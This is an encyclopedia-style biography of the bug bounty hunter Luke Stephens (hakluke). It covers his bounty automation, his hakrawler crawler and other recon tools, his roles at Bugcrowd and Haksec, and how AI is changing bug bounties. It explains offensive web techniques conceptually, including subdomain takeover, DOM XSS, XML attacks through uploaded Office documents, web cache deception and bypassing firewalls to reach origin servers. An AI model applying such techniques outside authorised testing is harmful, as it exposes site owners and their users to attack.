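# Luke Stephens (hakluke): bug bounty hunter, tool author and founder of Haksec

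## From web development to bug bounties

Luke Stephens, who goes by hakluke online, is an Australian security tester and bug bounty hunter. He wrote hakrawler, an open-source program for mapping websites, worked as a manager at the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, and founded the security testing firm Haksec. Most of the detail about his early career comes from interviews with him and articles he wrote for security companies.

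### How bug bounties and pentests work

A bug bounty is a reward an organisation pays to an outsider who reports a security flaw under published rules. The organisation first publishes a scope, which lists the websites and apps outsiders may attack and the techniques they may not use. If the program is public, anyone can then start testing. A hunter who finds a flaw writes a report showing how to reproduce it. Pentester Land's *Conference notes*, from a 2017 talk on how to fail at bug bounties, list some of what the report should explain: why the company ought to act, whether the attack needs the victim to do anything, and whether it affects one user or many. Those details matter because the reward depends on the flaw's impact, meaning the harm an attacker could do with it.

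Next, somebody triages the report, checking whether the flaw is real, whether anyone has already reported it, and how serious it is. Many companies leave this to a bug bounty platform. In *Uprising in the Valley*, Fisher describes how firms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd came to receive and triage reports for their customers. The severity rating depends on the type of flaw and the importance of the affected system, but the company decides how much to pay for each rating, as a Teleport podcast with the hunter Ben Sadeghipour explains. If two hunters find the same flaw, the first to report it normally gets the money, and the second gets a notice that the report is a duplicate.

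Most bug bounty hunters have poor odds of success. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* reviews a study of 61 HackerOne programs over 23 months and Facebook's program over 45 months. The 7% of participants who had sold ten or more bugs received 1,622 bounties, and the other 93% received 2,523. At the public programs of Google, Facebook and GitHub, only 4–5% of reported bugs qualified for payment.

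In a penetration test, or pentest, a client hires a tester for a fixed number of days, names the systems to attack, and receives a report at the end. The client wants thorough coverage and some assurance that the systems are sound, so the tester follows an established method. The fee doesn't depend on how many flaws the tester finds.

### A music degree and a first security job

In SecurityStories' *Featuring Luke Stephens*, Stephens lists a Bachelor of Music and the OSCP, a hacking certificate, as his two qualifications. He advises readers against the music degree, which did nothing for his security career, though he says it was fun. He also played trumpet in a band that reached the finals of *Australia's Got Talent*. In Detectify's *Meet a Hacker Hero* (2021), he traces his interest in computers to seeing *The Matrix* at a friend's birthday party.

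Stephens's first IT job was in web development. He grew curious about security and persuaded his manager to pay for the OSCP, a certificate from the training company Offensive Security. In *Two Years of Bug Bounty Hunting*, another hunter, cinzinga, counts the OSCP among the hands-on certificates rather than those that mainly test theory. After Stephens passed, the same employer hired him as a junior pentester, according to Cybr's *How a pentester struggled with bug bounties until this new mindset helped*.

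By his own account, he was good at the job. In a post for Bugcrowd, he recalls starting a new engagement at nine in the morning and sometimes finding a SQL injection before ten. (SQL injection is a flaw that lets an outsider send commands to a website's database.) On another pentest, he found a way to control heavy machinery in a factory. He also followed bounty hunters on Twitter, some of whom announced $10,000 rewards for the kinds of bugs he regularly found at work. He began to estimate what his own finds would earn as bounties, counting $5,000 for a SQL injection, and concluded that hunting would be an easy sideline.

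Stephens opened accounts on HackerOne and Bugcrowd, left them idle for a long time, and then started hunting in the evenings. Months passed before he found anything valid. He blamed his method, telling Cybr, "I was basically just performing penetration tests on the targets". Hundreds of people had already applied the standard pentesting method to every well-known public program. A SQL injection that a tester can find within an hour may survive on a client's private system, where few skilled people have looked, but on a public program somebody has probably reported it already.

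Judging by the payment figures, any newcomer would probably also go months without a valid bug, whatever their method. But Stephens had about a year of full-time pentesting behind him and was finding the same classes of bug at work, which makes his explanation more convincing than a beginner's would be.

### The shubs talk

A talk at a security meetup in Sydney changed his approach. Stephens no longer remembers which meetup it was, but he remembers that the speaker was Shubham Shah, a bounty hunter known as shubs whom he already followed online. Shah had quit a pentesting job to hunt bounties, as Security Conversations' *Shubs Shah on finding riches (and lessons) from bug bounty hacking* (2021) recounts, and had co-founded Assetnote, which monitors its customers' internet-facing systems for flaws. He spoke about using automation to find interesting targets and ephemeral bugs, which exist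 only briefly.

Stephens came away with a broader idea, which he later shared with other pentesters in his post for Bugcrowd. He argued that pentesters are paid for their time and bounty hunters for their impact, so hunters should look where a pentest would not reach. Many of those gaps come from time limits. Suppose a pentest lasts five days, but a tool that guesses the names of hidden pages needs ten days to get through its list. If the tool would find an unprotected administration page on the sixth day, the pentester would miss it, but a bounty hunter could find it because they can let the tool run for a month.

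The same patience lets a hunter read a site's JavaScript, the code it runs in the visitor's browser, and work out what every line does. It also allows for long shots, such as leaving test code in an ordinary web form and waiting, possibly for months, until an employee opens the entry in an internal tool and the code runs there.

Stephens went on to build tools for change monitoring, which means checking a target repeatedly and alerting the hunter when something new appears. He explained it to Cybr with a hypothetical example about Tesla. Hundreds of people have surely tried to attack the search bar on Tesla's website with cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, so one more attempt is close to worthless. But suppose the hunter has a program that regularly downloads the site's JavaScript files and compares each with the last saved copy.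 One day the file that handles searches is different, and the program sends an alert.

The hunter now has a short piece of new code to check for DOM XSS, a type of XSS in which the page's own JavaScript takes text that an attacker can influence, such as part of a web address, and writes it into the page without making it safe. If Tesla's developers introduced that mistake in the update, earlier testing could not have caught it because the code did not exist yet. The alert doesn't identify a flaw, and many changes will be harmless, but it gives the hunter a head start on everyone who isn't watching for changes.

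In Assetnote's *Hacking on Bug Bounties for Four Years* (2020), Shah writes that Uber, his main target, had learned to put its sensitive internal sites behind a login service. An employee might still switch that protection off briefly, perhaps to test something, or launch a new site without it. Only a hunter who checks continuously is likely to notice.

### From a bash script to a hundred servers

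Stephens went home and started automating. *Creating the perfect bug bounty automation* (Hakluke, 2021) describes this mostly as a series of mistakes. His first attempt was a script of about 100 lines in bash, the command language of Unix-like systems. He told Cybr that he wrote it to watch programs for changes, but the version he published is a simpler scan. It collects a company's subdomains (addresses such as shop.example.com), keeps the ones that respond, guesses at hidden files on each, and checks whether the site has exposed the folder where developers keep their source code history. He ran it overnight and slept badly from excitement, but by morning it had crashed partway through without finding any bugs.

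The script was slow, it kept its results in loose text files, and a failure in any one tool stopped everything. So he rewrote it in Python with Django, a framework for building web applications, and put the results in a database that linked each company to its subdomains, open ports and known flaws. Django also recorded when each entry was created, so he could do simple change monitoring by querying the database for subdomains that had appeared in the past hour.

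Two other hunters, codingo_ and sml555_, joined him to write modules that each detected a particular kind of flaw, and they started earning bounties. But scanning was too slow. They had millions of subdomains to scan, and at one minute each, two million would take nearly four years. They wanted to finish in under an hour. Running many scans at once on a single server exhausted its memory and processor, so they rented lots of cheap servers and had each one fetch jobs from a shared list in the database.

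That also failed at first, because several servers would read the list at the same moment and take the same job, so every job ran ten times or more. Locking the list while one server read it stopped the duplication but made the whole system very slow. Stephens asked an online Django community for help, and a stranger suggested RabbitMQ, a message broker (a program that holds a queue of jobs and hands them out to workers). Using RabbitMQ, the group scaled up to 100 servers at $5 each. By simple division, 100 servers checking one subdomain at a time would still need about two weeks to check two million. Stephens doesn't say whether they ever reached the one-hour goal, only that scans took "a fraction of the time".

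The automated system made money. Stephens writes that the three found "a lot of bugs" because they were among the first to hunt at that scale, so they were often the first to notice when a target became vulnerable. He doesn't say how many bugs they found or how much they earned in total. The automated finds also gave them more time to hack by hand. All three eventually took jobs at Bugcrowd and switched the automated system off because they no longer had time for it.

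By the time Stephens returned to the idea, scanning for easy flaws had become common and no longer paid him much. He moved towards manual hacking and studying popular software for misconfigurations that many companies might share. Automation still helped with the latter. Once he knew of a weakness in a WordPress plugin, for example, he could use an up-to-date database of targets to find everyone who ran it.

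### His first report

Stephens told Detectify that the first bug he submitted to a bounty program was a CloudFront subdomain takeover, which he said is "not even possible anymore". CloudFront is Amazon's service for delivering web pages quickly from servers around the world. To use it for shop.example.com, a company creates a configuration, which Amazon calls a distribution, that lists that name. The company also edits its records in DNS, the internet's address book, so that visitors to shop.example.com go to CloudFront.

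If a company deleted the distribution but forgot to remove its DNS record, visitors were still sent to CloudFront, where the name was now unclaimed. An outsider could open an Amazon account, create a new distribution, list shop.example.com in it, and publish anything under the company's address. Loeb (2018), in *Don't Call AWS' CloudFront Hijacking Problem a Vulnerability*, reported that Matt Westfall, an analyst at the security firm MindPoint Group, had shown how subdomains of legitimate sites could be hijacked this way. Amazon declined to call it a vulnerability, but Loeb thought it was fundamentally a flaw in CloudFront.

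The bounty for such a find depended on what an attacker could do with the subdomain. Shah's published list of his bounties includes a CloudFront takeover from November 2016 that paid $250. Two other subdomain takeovers on the list, from May 2020, paid $2,500 each because he could use them to capture login cookies and get into people's accounts.

Stephens didn't say why the trick stopped working, but Amazon made two changes that probably explain it. *Continually Enhancing Domain Security on Amazon CloudFront* describes the first, which was to warn customers who were about to leave a DNS record dangling. SecurityWeek relayed Amazon's view that such cases were very rare. Then, on 8 April 2019, AWS (2019) announced that anyone adding a domain name to a distribution must attach a security certificate that covers the name. Certificate authorities issue these only to people who can prove they control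 the domain, which an outsider who has found a forgotten DNS record normally can't do. AWS still requires the certificate in its current documentation. If this is the change Stephens had in mind, he sent his first report before April 2019.

### Three types of hunter

Stephens sorts bounty hunters into three types. Some rely almost entirely on automation, and he gives the hunter todayisnew as an example. Deep divers pick one web application and study it as thoroughly as possible. Hybrids do some of both. Stephens favours the hybrid approach, in which tools find the easy flaws and people concentrate on complicated applications. At the time, he expected that tools would still need human help for a very long while.

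Shah's figures suggest how the hybrid approach divides work between automation and people. He earned $635,387 on HackerOne in a little over four years, and at least 62 of his bugs, or 18%, came directly from automation. Most of his bugs began with an automated search for a company's systems, but a person then had to inspect and exploit what it found. This is one very successful hunter's record, and he attributed less than a fifth of his bugs to automation alone even though he was selling an automated product when he published it.

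Stephens told Cybr that he has never stayed with a single program for long, and he believes this has hurt him as a hunter. Many hunters had told him it is better to stay, and he advises others to resist the early urge to switch programs. Shah's experience supports this advice. He concentrated on Uber for years and calls his knowledge of how its engineers build and release software "absolutely key". The study that Trail of Bits reviewed complicates the advice a little, since the top 1% of hunters submitted bugs to nearly five programs each on average, though that is still a small fraction of the hundreds open at any time.

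## Hakrawler and his other open-source tools

Stephens advises hunters to look where other people haven't, but this only helps if they know what a site contains. They find out through reconnaissance, or recon, which means mapping a target's websites, pages and services before looking for flaws. Recon might reveal an old returns form, or a script that only the account settings page loads, which other hunters may well have overlooked.

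Stephens wrote the crawler hakrawler to find pages and files like these. It opens a web page, collects its links, and follows them to find more pages. SourceForge (2026), a site that distributes open-source software, lists it as a recon tool for finding links and scripts that may expose hidden functions. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, Stephens created the project on the code-sharing site GitHub on 15 December 2019. He keeps it in an account for personal projects, separate from Haksec.

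### How hakrawler works

A hunter runs hakrawler by typing a command in a terminal. The program reads web addresses from standard input, the channel through which one command-line program can receive text from another. The first example in the README (the instructions that accompany the code) on GitHub is:

```
echo https://google.com | hakrawler
```

Here `echo` prints the address, and the vertical bar, called a pipe, passes it to hakrawler. A hunter with a thousand addresses can put them in a file and pipe the file in instead.

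hakrawler fetches each page with Colly, a free library for writing crawlers in the programming language Go. It then searches the page's code for links, for the addresses that forms send their data to, and for the locations of JavaScript files. It prints what it finds, one address per line, then follows the links and does the same on the next pages until it reaches a set depth, which is 2 by default.

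The form addresses are useful because they are endpoints, where an application accepts requests, and many flaws lie in how an application handles what people send it. Hunters can use the script locations to find files to read, or to save and compare later if they monitor for changes. Hakrawler relies on Colly for most of its functions, and Stephens describes his tool as "basically a simple implementation" of Colly.

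The Colly library gives the starting page a depth of 1 and refuses any request deeper than the set limit (Tauber, 2018). Each followed link gets the depth of its parent page plus one, according to a line of Colly's code quoted in a GitHub feature request. So if hakrawler's `-d` option sets Colly's limit, as it appears to, `-d 1` fetches only the starting page and `-d 2` also fetches the pages it links to. By default, Colly won't fetch the same address twice, so two pages that link to each other can't trap it in a loop.

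Suppose an invented bookshop at https://books.example has six pages:

| Page | What hakrawler can find on it |
|---|---|
| Home page | Links to /catalogue and /account; the script /main.js |
| /catalogue | A link to /returns; a search form that sends to /search |
| /account | Links to /returns and /export; the script /account.js |
| /returns | A link to /refund-upload |
| /export | Nothing |
| /refund-upload | Nothing |

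At depth 1, hakrawler fetches the home page and prints three addresses: /catalogue, /account and /main.js. It doesn't open the catalogue or account pages, so it misses any address linked only from those pages.

At depth 2, it also fetches those two pages and prints five more lines. The catalogue yields /returns and /search, and the account page yields /returns, /export and /account.js. The full output has eight lines but only seven different addresses, because /returns appears twice. The `-u` option removes the repeat.

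The hunter now knows that the returns and export pages exist, although hakrawler has opened neither. It hasn't found /refund-upload, because only the returns page links to it. A crawl at depth 3 would find that page, and pages that accept files from strangers are a good place to look for flaws. On a real site, though, each extra level can multiply the number of pages to fetch.

Other options change where hakrawler goes and what it prints. `-subs` lets it follow links to subdomains, such as help.books.example. `-json` prints the results as JSON, a format with labelled fields that other programs can read reliably, and `-s` shows whether each address came from a link, a form or a script. `-h` adds extra information to every request, such as a login cookie, so that hakrawler can reach the pages a logged-in customer sees. However, hakrawler may also follow the logout link and end the customer's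 session.

### What it misses

Stephens warns in the README that hakrawler commonly returns no addresses. This usually happens when the hunter enters https://example.com and the site redirects to https://www.example.com. The second address is a subdomain of the first, and hakrawler excludes subdomains by default, so it prints nothing. The hunter can fix this by entering the www address or by adding `-subs` to include subdomains.

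The first fix keeps the crawl narrower, because `-subs` may also take the crawler to subdomains that the bounty program's rules prohibit. The failure is easy to spot with one site, but a hunter crawling thousands could easily miss that some produced no output.

hakrawler also misses links that don't exist until a page's scripts run. Many modern sites send the browser an almost empty page and a large JavaScript file, which then builds the menus and buttons. Colly reads the page as the server sent it, so hakrawler would print the location of the JavaScript file but none of the links that the file creates. Trickest, a company that runs security tools for its customers, recommends katana for such sites. That crawler can load pages in a headless browser, which is a real browser without a visible window, and collect the links after the scripts have run. This is slower and heavier than reading the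 page's code, which is a reason to keep hakrawler for simpler sites.

A crawler that only follows links can't find a page that nothing links to, such as an administration page whose address staff have memorized. A hunter can look for such pages by guessing addresses or searching web archives for old ones. For the archives, Trickest suggests gau, which collects addresses without sending requests to the target.

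### The early version and release 2.1

The first versions of hakrawler did more of this work. Kali Linux Tutorials' *Hakrawler* describes a tool that looked for subdomains and related domains as well as forms, endpoints and scripts. It could take addresses from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and from two files that many sites publish for search engines. The sitemap.xml file lists pages the owner wants search engines to find, while robots.txt lists pages the owner wants them to skip, which can make robots.txt more interesting to a hunter. The tool could also search inside JavaScript files for more links.

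A repost of the early README, *Hakrawler*, includes a sample run against bugcrowd.com. In it, hakrawler labelled each line of output by type, and the results included more than 20 pages from the sitemap and the subdomains tracker.bugcrowd.com and forum.bugcrowd.com. Stephens thanked codingo and sml555, his partners in the automated bug hunting system, for testing the tool and suggesting ideas. Corben Leo added the search for links inside scripts, and cablej tidied the code.

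The later version dropped the archive, sitemap and robots.txt searches, along with the coloured labels. Its default scope is also narrower. The early version included subdomains unless the user chose otherwise, so a redirect to www probably wouldn't have stopped it. It also had a "yolo" setting that put everything in scope, which is risky under a bounty program's rules.

The simpler design suits people who already have separate tools for subdomains and archives. Anyone who wants a crawler that still reads sitemaps and robots.txt can use *xcrawl3r* (pkg.go.dev, 2025), a similar program.

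In May 2022, Stephens published release 2.1 of hakrawler, hoping that a formal release would prompt Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with a large collection of security tools, to update its copy. He had learned that this copy was old and "a bit buggy", he writes in the release note on SourceForge (2022). Release 2.1 was more stable and had options for using a proxy, setting time limits, printing JSON and skipping very large pages.

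Kali evidently did update, since its *hakrawler* page, dated February 2024, lists all four of those options. The page lacks three options in the current README, including one that limits the crawl to a single folder of a site. Stephens still advises installing hakrawler another way.

### How many people use it

Hakrawler had 4,236 GitHub stars in mid-2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, and 4,700 in May 2025. By August 2026 it had about 5,150, so it was still gaining roughly 400 a year. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest in the tool rather than use. People can star hakrawler without ever running it, and those who install it through Kali may never visit its GitHub page.

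Packages are somewhat better evidence of use, because somebody has to prepare and maintain each one. Besides Kali's package, version 2.1 is in the software collection that MyNixOS indexes, and Trickest offers hakrawler to its customers. None of this shows how many people use it. Twenty-five people have contributed code, which suggests that at least some users cared enough to fix or extend it. However, at least one public tool list puts it under "Legacy & Inactive Projects".

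### Chaining small programs

Stephens designed hakrawler as one step in a chain of small programs, each of which does one job and passes its results on as plain text. His README gives this example:

```
echo google.com | haktrails subdomains | httpx | hakrawler
```

The first program, haktrails, looks up Google's subdomains. Then httpx keeps the ones that respond to web requests, and hakrawler crawls those. A hunter can reorder the steps or replace any of them without rewriting the others. Trickest, for instance, also runs httpx after hakrawler to remove addresses that no longer work.

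A mistake early in the chain carries through to the end, so if haktrails misses a subdomain, hakrawler will never crawl it. A simple chain also keeps no record of earlier runs. Such a record was one of the things Stephens wanted when he replaced his first bash script with a database.

haktrails is another of Stephens's own tools, which he put on GitHub in March 2021. It doesn't contact the target at all. Instead, it queries SecurityTrails, a company that sells records of domain names and their owners. As well as subdomains, it can return other domains that probably belong to the same company, and older DNS records. SecurityTrails sponsored the tool, and in GitHub's *haktrails* README, Stephens recommends its data package for bounty hunters. He also warns that the tool makes it easy to run up costs: looking up the subdomains of 10,000 domains uses 10,000 credits.

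Stephens created hakrevdns four days after hakrawler. DNS normally turns a name such as example.com into an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. Hakrevdns does the reverse in bulk, according to pkg.go.dev's *hakrevdns* (2024). In the README's example, Stephens feeds it a block of 256 IP addresses and gets back names such as securepayments.paypal.com and smsapi.paypal.com. A hunter who knows which addresses a company owns can use the tool to find systems that no web page links to. The tool works only where the owner has published a name for the address. Hakrevdns had 1,492 stars in April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *hakrevdns* entry.

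In May 2022, Stephens added hakoriginfinder, which helps hunters find the server behind a web application firewall. Many companies put such a firewall in front of their site to block requests that look like attacks. The site itself runs on another machine, called the origin server. If the origin server accepts direct connections, a hunter who finds its IP address can test the site without the firewall interfering.

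According to Ecosyste.ms' *hakoriginfinder* entry, the tool first fetches a page normally and saves it. It then requests the same page from every IP address on a list and measures how much each reply differs from the saved copy. It uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. By default, a distance of up to about 5 counts as a match.

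In Stephens's example, the correct server scores 0 and the wrong ones score 56,290, so the result is obvious. But on a site that puts a long random code into every copy of a page, two copies from the same server could differ by more than 5 characters, and the tool would reject the correct server unless the hunter raised the limit.

Not all of his tools became popular. In April 2020, he published hakq, which spreads commands over many computers, something he had needed to do when scanning millions of subdomains. In his README, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *hakq* entry, he calls it "not ready for production use" and asks others to help finish it. He also warns that a careless setup would let a stranger run commands on the user's machine. He last changed the code in July 2020, and by March 2025 the project had 37 stars.

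## Bugcrowd, Haksec and HackerContent

Stephens had just started a full-time job at Bugcrowd when he published hakq in April 2020. He already knew the company as a hunter. He told Cybr that someone he had worked with on his bug reports took a job there and later brought him onto the team. On 24 March 2020, Stephens introduced himself to Bugcrowd's hunters and customers as its new Manager of Quality Assurance and Training.

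### Managing triage at Bugcrowd

As part of the job, Stephens led reviews of appeals alongside his hunting partner codingo. A hunter who disagreed with the outcome of a report could email its ID to Bugcrowd and ask a senior employee to look again. An appeal could matter a lot to a hunter, since a report wrongly marked as a duplicate loses the whole bounty. The reviewers also worked for Bugcrowd, so the reviews were not independent.

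He also told hunters to expect changes that would make triage significantly faster. After a couple of years of hunting, he considered the wait for a decision one of the biggest frustrations. He later told Cybr that he constantly revised the triage process to improve it for hunters, but he gave no waiting times from before or after, so it's unclear how much he improved it.

Stephens told Cybr that his job title didn't fully describe the work. He built a team of new triagers, who went through Bugcrowd's training program before starting. He also answered hunters who complained on social media about their results, wrote posts, made videos and ran a virtual hacking conference. The conference was probably LevelUp0x06, since Bugcrowd published his post celebrating that event on 19 April 2020, less than a month after announcing his appointment.

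### What scanners miss

In October 2020, Stephens wrote a post for Bugcrowd about flaws that automated checks overlook in APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from an application. He imagines an endpoint, /api/users/123, that returns the details of user number 123. How much it should return depends on who is asking:

| Who is asking | What they should receive |
|---|---|
| Someone who hasn't logged in | Name and profile picture |
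| An ordinary user | The same, plus biography and recent posts |
| An administrator | All of that, plus home address and email |

Then a developer forgets to apply the restrictions, and anyone on the internet can look up every user's home address. The company runs three automated checks before release, and all of them miss the mistake. The first tests only whether the endpoint returns the necessary data without errors, so it passes even though the endpoint also returns data it shouldn't. The second scans the code for hundreds of known types of flaw but has no information about this application's user roles. The third attacks the running API with Burp Suite, a popular web testing program, and finds nothing for the same reason.

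Stephens concludes that companies need people to test their APIs, and ends by recommending Bugcrowd's services. His example supports a slightly narrower conclusion, that somebody has to know who is allowed to see what and think of checking it. A developer could then write a test that requests the page without logging in and fails if an address comes back, which would catch the mistake every time. But a developer who forgot the restriction may well forget the test too, which is a good reason to have an outsider look.

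He adds that Bugcrowd's API submissions had doubled in a year and that this flaw was one of the most common types. More hunters or more APIs in scope could explain the doubling. The flaw's frequency is better evidence for his argument, because hunters were finding it in systems that companies had already released.

### Haksec and Detectify Crowdsource

Stephens resigned from Bugcrowd in 2021 to start Haksec, a consultancy that sells pentests. He had left by 24 August, when he signed an article as Haksec's founder. He returned to the kind of work he had done in his first security job and kept hunting bounties.

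He also joined Detectify Crowdsource, a private network of hackers run by Detectify, a Swedish-founded company that sells automated security scanning. Dark Reading's *Luke Stephens (aka Hakluke)*, an author profile from around this time, lists him as a security researcher for Detectify and the founder of Haksec.

Unlike an ordinary bounty program, Crowdsource can pay a hacker more than once for the same report. Detectify's *what is crowdsource* explains that the company turns a reported flaw in a commonly used technology into an automated check, runs the check on its customers' systems and rewards the hacker for each "hit".

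Suppose a hacker finds a flaw in a WordPress plugin that 40 Detectify customers use. To collect 40 ordinary bounties, they would need to find each company, confirm that it had a bounty program covering the site, and report the flaw before anyone else. Through Crowdsource, they could write one report and earn a reward for all 40. This suited Stephens, who looked for weaknesses in popular software. Crowdsource wouldn't help with the API mistake in his Bugcrowd post, because the rules about who may see a home address are specific to one company's application.

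In November 2021, he made a broader case for this kind of work in a guest post on Detectify's blog, *Crowdsourced security is now a need, not a nice to have* (Hakluke, 2021). He calls cybersecurity a weird industry because its ultimate goal should be to eradicate itself, yet after half a century its market is worth about $220 billion and still growing. Companies also have far more systems to protect than they once did, so the growth doesn't show that security is getting worse. Stephens had an interest in the conclusion because he was one of the crowdsourced hackers whose work Detectify was selling.

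### Looking for overlooked bugs

Stephens advised looking for neglected types of flaw as well as neglected targets. He told Cybr that a beginner who knows an obscure type of flaw can do very well, because many people compete to find the popular ones. Another option is to learn the weaknesses of a particular framework or library and then look for bounty programs whose targets use it.

He and Farah Hawa, a hacker who makes educational videos, gave examples in *10 Types of Web Vulnerabilities that are Often Missed* (Hakluke and Hawa, 2021). One is a second-order version of the subdomain takeover, the type of bug in his first report. The company's own DNS records are in order, but one of its pages loads a script from somebody else's domain, which is open to takeover. Whoever claims that domain can run code on the company's page.

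A hunter finds these by crawling the target's pages, extracting every outside domain they refer to, and checking whether each can be taken over. Hakluke and Hawa say most people who look for takeovers skip this because it takes an extra step.

Another example uses Microsoft Office documents. A .docx file is a ZIP archive of files in XML, a format for structured text. A website that extracts information from an uploaded document has to read some of that XML, and if the program reading it is badly configured, it will follow an instruction in the file to fetch something from another address. The hunter unzips a document, adds an instruction to contact a server they control, zips it up again and uploads it. If the server receives a request, the site is vulnerable. According to the article, the main programs for reading Office files have probably fixed this flaw, but it still turns up where developers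 have written their own program or haven't updated an old one.

Web cache deception exploits a difference in how a website and its cache handle the same address. A cache keeps copies of public files so that it can deliver them quickly. Some caches select files by the end of the address, so they save anything ending in .js, the usual ending for a JavaScript file. An attacker gets a logged-in customer to open example.com/profile.php/nonexistent.js. The site ignores the last part and returns the customer's profile, but the cache saves the page because the address ends in .js. The attacker then opens the same address and reads the saved copy.

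Hakluke and Hawa don't give figures for how often hunters miss each flaw. They admit that one of the ten, hiding a script in an SVG image, is well known, but they include it because it is still so common. Publishing such a list also makes it less useful, since every reader can now look in the same places, so the advice to search for obscure bugs should stay useful longer than the examples.

### Learning by doing

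In his interview with SecurityStories, Stephens recommends alternating learning with practice instead of studying for a long time before starting. He learns what his current project requires and rarely watches a tutorial just because it might be useful someday.

*Hakluke's huge list of resources for beginner hackers* (Hakluke, 2021) recommends 11 YouTube channels, seven sets of practice labs, and many blogs, forums and other people's lists. One of the channels is Stephens's own, which has instructional videos, explanations of bug reports, and videos about careers and mindset. Stephens hasn't gone through everything on the list himself, and he advises readers to learn a little regularly rather than try to finish it.

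The labs fit his rule best. PentesterLab, for instance, has students exploit realistic flaws in working applications. PortSwigger, which makes Burp Suite, offers many free labs, with solutions for anyone who gets stuck.

Stephens's own projects show a disadvantage of learning only what he needs at the time. In *Creating the perfect bug bounty automation*, he describes replacing the Django system that he, codingo and sml555_ had switched off. It was one enormous program that didn't work well with other tools. Small tools joined by pipes were more flexible, but they had no database and ran on only one machine. He wanted both, so he wrote two new programs that he could use separately or together.

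The first, hakstore, kept the database and let him query it with short commands, such as one to list every subdomain in Tesla's program. The second, hakscale, spread work over many servers. He gave it a file of web addresses and a command, and it created a copy of the command for each address and queued the copies. Each server ran 20 jobs at a time from the queue and sent back the results, which appeared on his screen as if his own computer had done the work.

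The system was very fast, but he was renting 100 servers around the clock for more than $500 a month and using them for only a fraction of that time. At the same rate, renting them for three days a month would have cost about $50. If a network fault stopped a result from coming back, he also got no alert and had no way to find out what had happened. He took the system offline.

Then he studied for two certificates in Amazon's cloud services and discovered that Amazon already sold services that solved both problems. One could add servers as the queue grew and remove them when it emptied, and another could set failed jobs aside for him to inspect. He wrote that knowing this earlier would have saved him a lot of time and frustration. He planned a fourth system using these services but hadn't built it when the article came out in November 2021.

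He advises anyone starting a similar project to find out first what open-source tools and cloud services already exist, and to plan before writing code. This conflicts somewhat with his rule, because he found Amazon's services while studying for exams, after the project that needed them. A beginner can follow both by briefly learning what is available and leaving the details until a project needs them. But someone who followed only the rule could spend months building a worse version of something they could have rented.

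Stephens told SecurityStories that people lose their curiosity and creativity as soon as they are employed in security, and he urged newcomers to keep both. In *staying sane in cybersecurity and dealing with burnout*, Stephens (2021) writes that the work demands creativity, technical skill and responsibility at an intensity that is hard to sustain, and that the industry has a severe mental health crisis. When he feels burnt out, he stops doing whatever is causing it and checks whether he is sleeping, eating, exercising and relaxing enough.

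### HackerContent

By the time he left Bugcrowd, Stephens had plenty of experience writing for security companies, and he used it to start a second business. HackerContent launched on 22 February 2022, according to Product Hunt's *HackerContent* (2022), a listing on a site for announcing new products. It offered to connect security companies with people who could make cybersecurity content for them, and to manage the companies' social media. Stephens describes it to SecurityStories as a marketing agency and says he now spends most of his time running it and Haksec.

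His articles for Detectify show how this sort of marketing can work. The one about automation is almost entirely a technical story for bounty hunters, a group Detectify didn't sell to. A short note at the end invites organisations that want similar scanning to consider Detectify's product. Hunters can learn from the article, and Detectify becomes known to people who understand the subject and may influence what their employers buy.

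His 2021 articles mostly taught people how to hack, but some of his later ones dealt with questions for companies choosing security products. Plushcap, which tracks companies' blog posts, lists two that he wrote for Detectify in March and April 2023. Both are about external attack surface management, the finding and checking of an organisation's internet-facing systems, which is what Detectify sells. The first compares it with two other categories of security product, and the second argues that a complete service should include web application scanning as well as monitoring.

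## What he says AI is doing to bug bounties

Stephens once told Cybr that tools would never fully replace human hunters, "or at least not for a very long time". He meant programs like his own, which rely on a person to devise the attack. AI models can now do much of that work. In mid-2026, he returned to the question in a post called "Are bug bounties cooked?" ("cooked" is slang for finished).

Stephens thinks bug bounties aren't finished, although AI has changed them a great deal. According to a July 2026 summary of his post in tl;dr sec's newsletter issue *Autonomous Vulnerability Hunting, GuardDog 3.0, Are Bug Bounties Cooked?*, finding critical bugs used to take years of intuition and knowledge of the target. Now anyone who subscribes to a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) can find the same bugs. This increases the supply of bugs while companies' demand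 for them stays the same, so payouts fall.

Stephens has business ties to several of the companies this affects. He used to work for Bugcrowd, and HackerContent sells marketing to security firms. He also hosted a panel on HackerOne's 2025 report. According to HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*, he said there that XSS bugs were declining for the first time, and described the growth of "bionic hackers", who combine their own creativity with AI's speed.

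### The supply of bugs

The surge was only months old when he wrote the post. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, dates the start of AI-driven volume at HackerOne to February 2026 and calls the time before it the "human-only submission era". That name can't be literally true, since HackerOne had already found in its 2025 report that 67% of researchers were using AI. Still, HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, though most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings.

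HackerOne reported in a 2026 press release that submissions had risen 76% over the year, with a record in March. More reports don't necessarily mean more bugs, but the company said it could still confirm about 25% of findings as exploitable. Critical and high-severity flaws made up 32%, up from the usual 26–28%. If these figures are right, Stephens is right about supply, and hunters are also finding more of the serious bugs.

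HackerOne's annual totals of valid reports grew much more slowly. Its *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* (2025) counts 84,900, and the next edition, HackerOne (2026), counts 92,194 for the year to June 2026, a rise of 9%. If report volume roughly doubled for the last five months of that year and the valid share stayed at a quarter, the total should have risen by about 40%. Either the valid share fell, or many valid reports were still waiting for triage when the count ended.

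The change in report quality is easier to see at curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about nearly every stage. He estimates that curl's library runs in thirty billion installations. In a May 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), he complained that curl had yet to see a single valid security report made with AI's help. He began banning anyone who sent "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written reports. Two months later, in *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that about 20% of that year's submissions were slop and about 5% identified genuine vulnerabilities.

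Curl closed its bounty program in January 2026 because of the slop, but reports kept coming and their quality improved. By April, volume had doubled again and maintainers were confirming around 15–16% of reports, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another of Stenberg's posts. Nearly every report showed signs of AI use.

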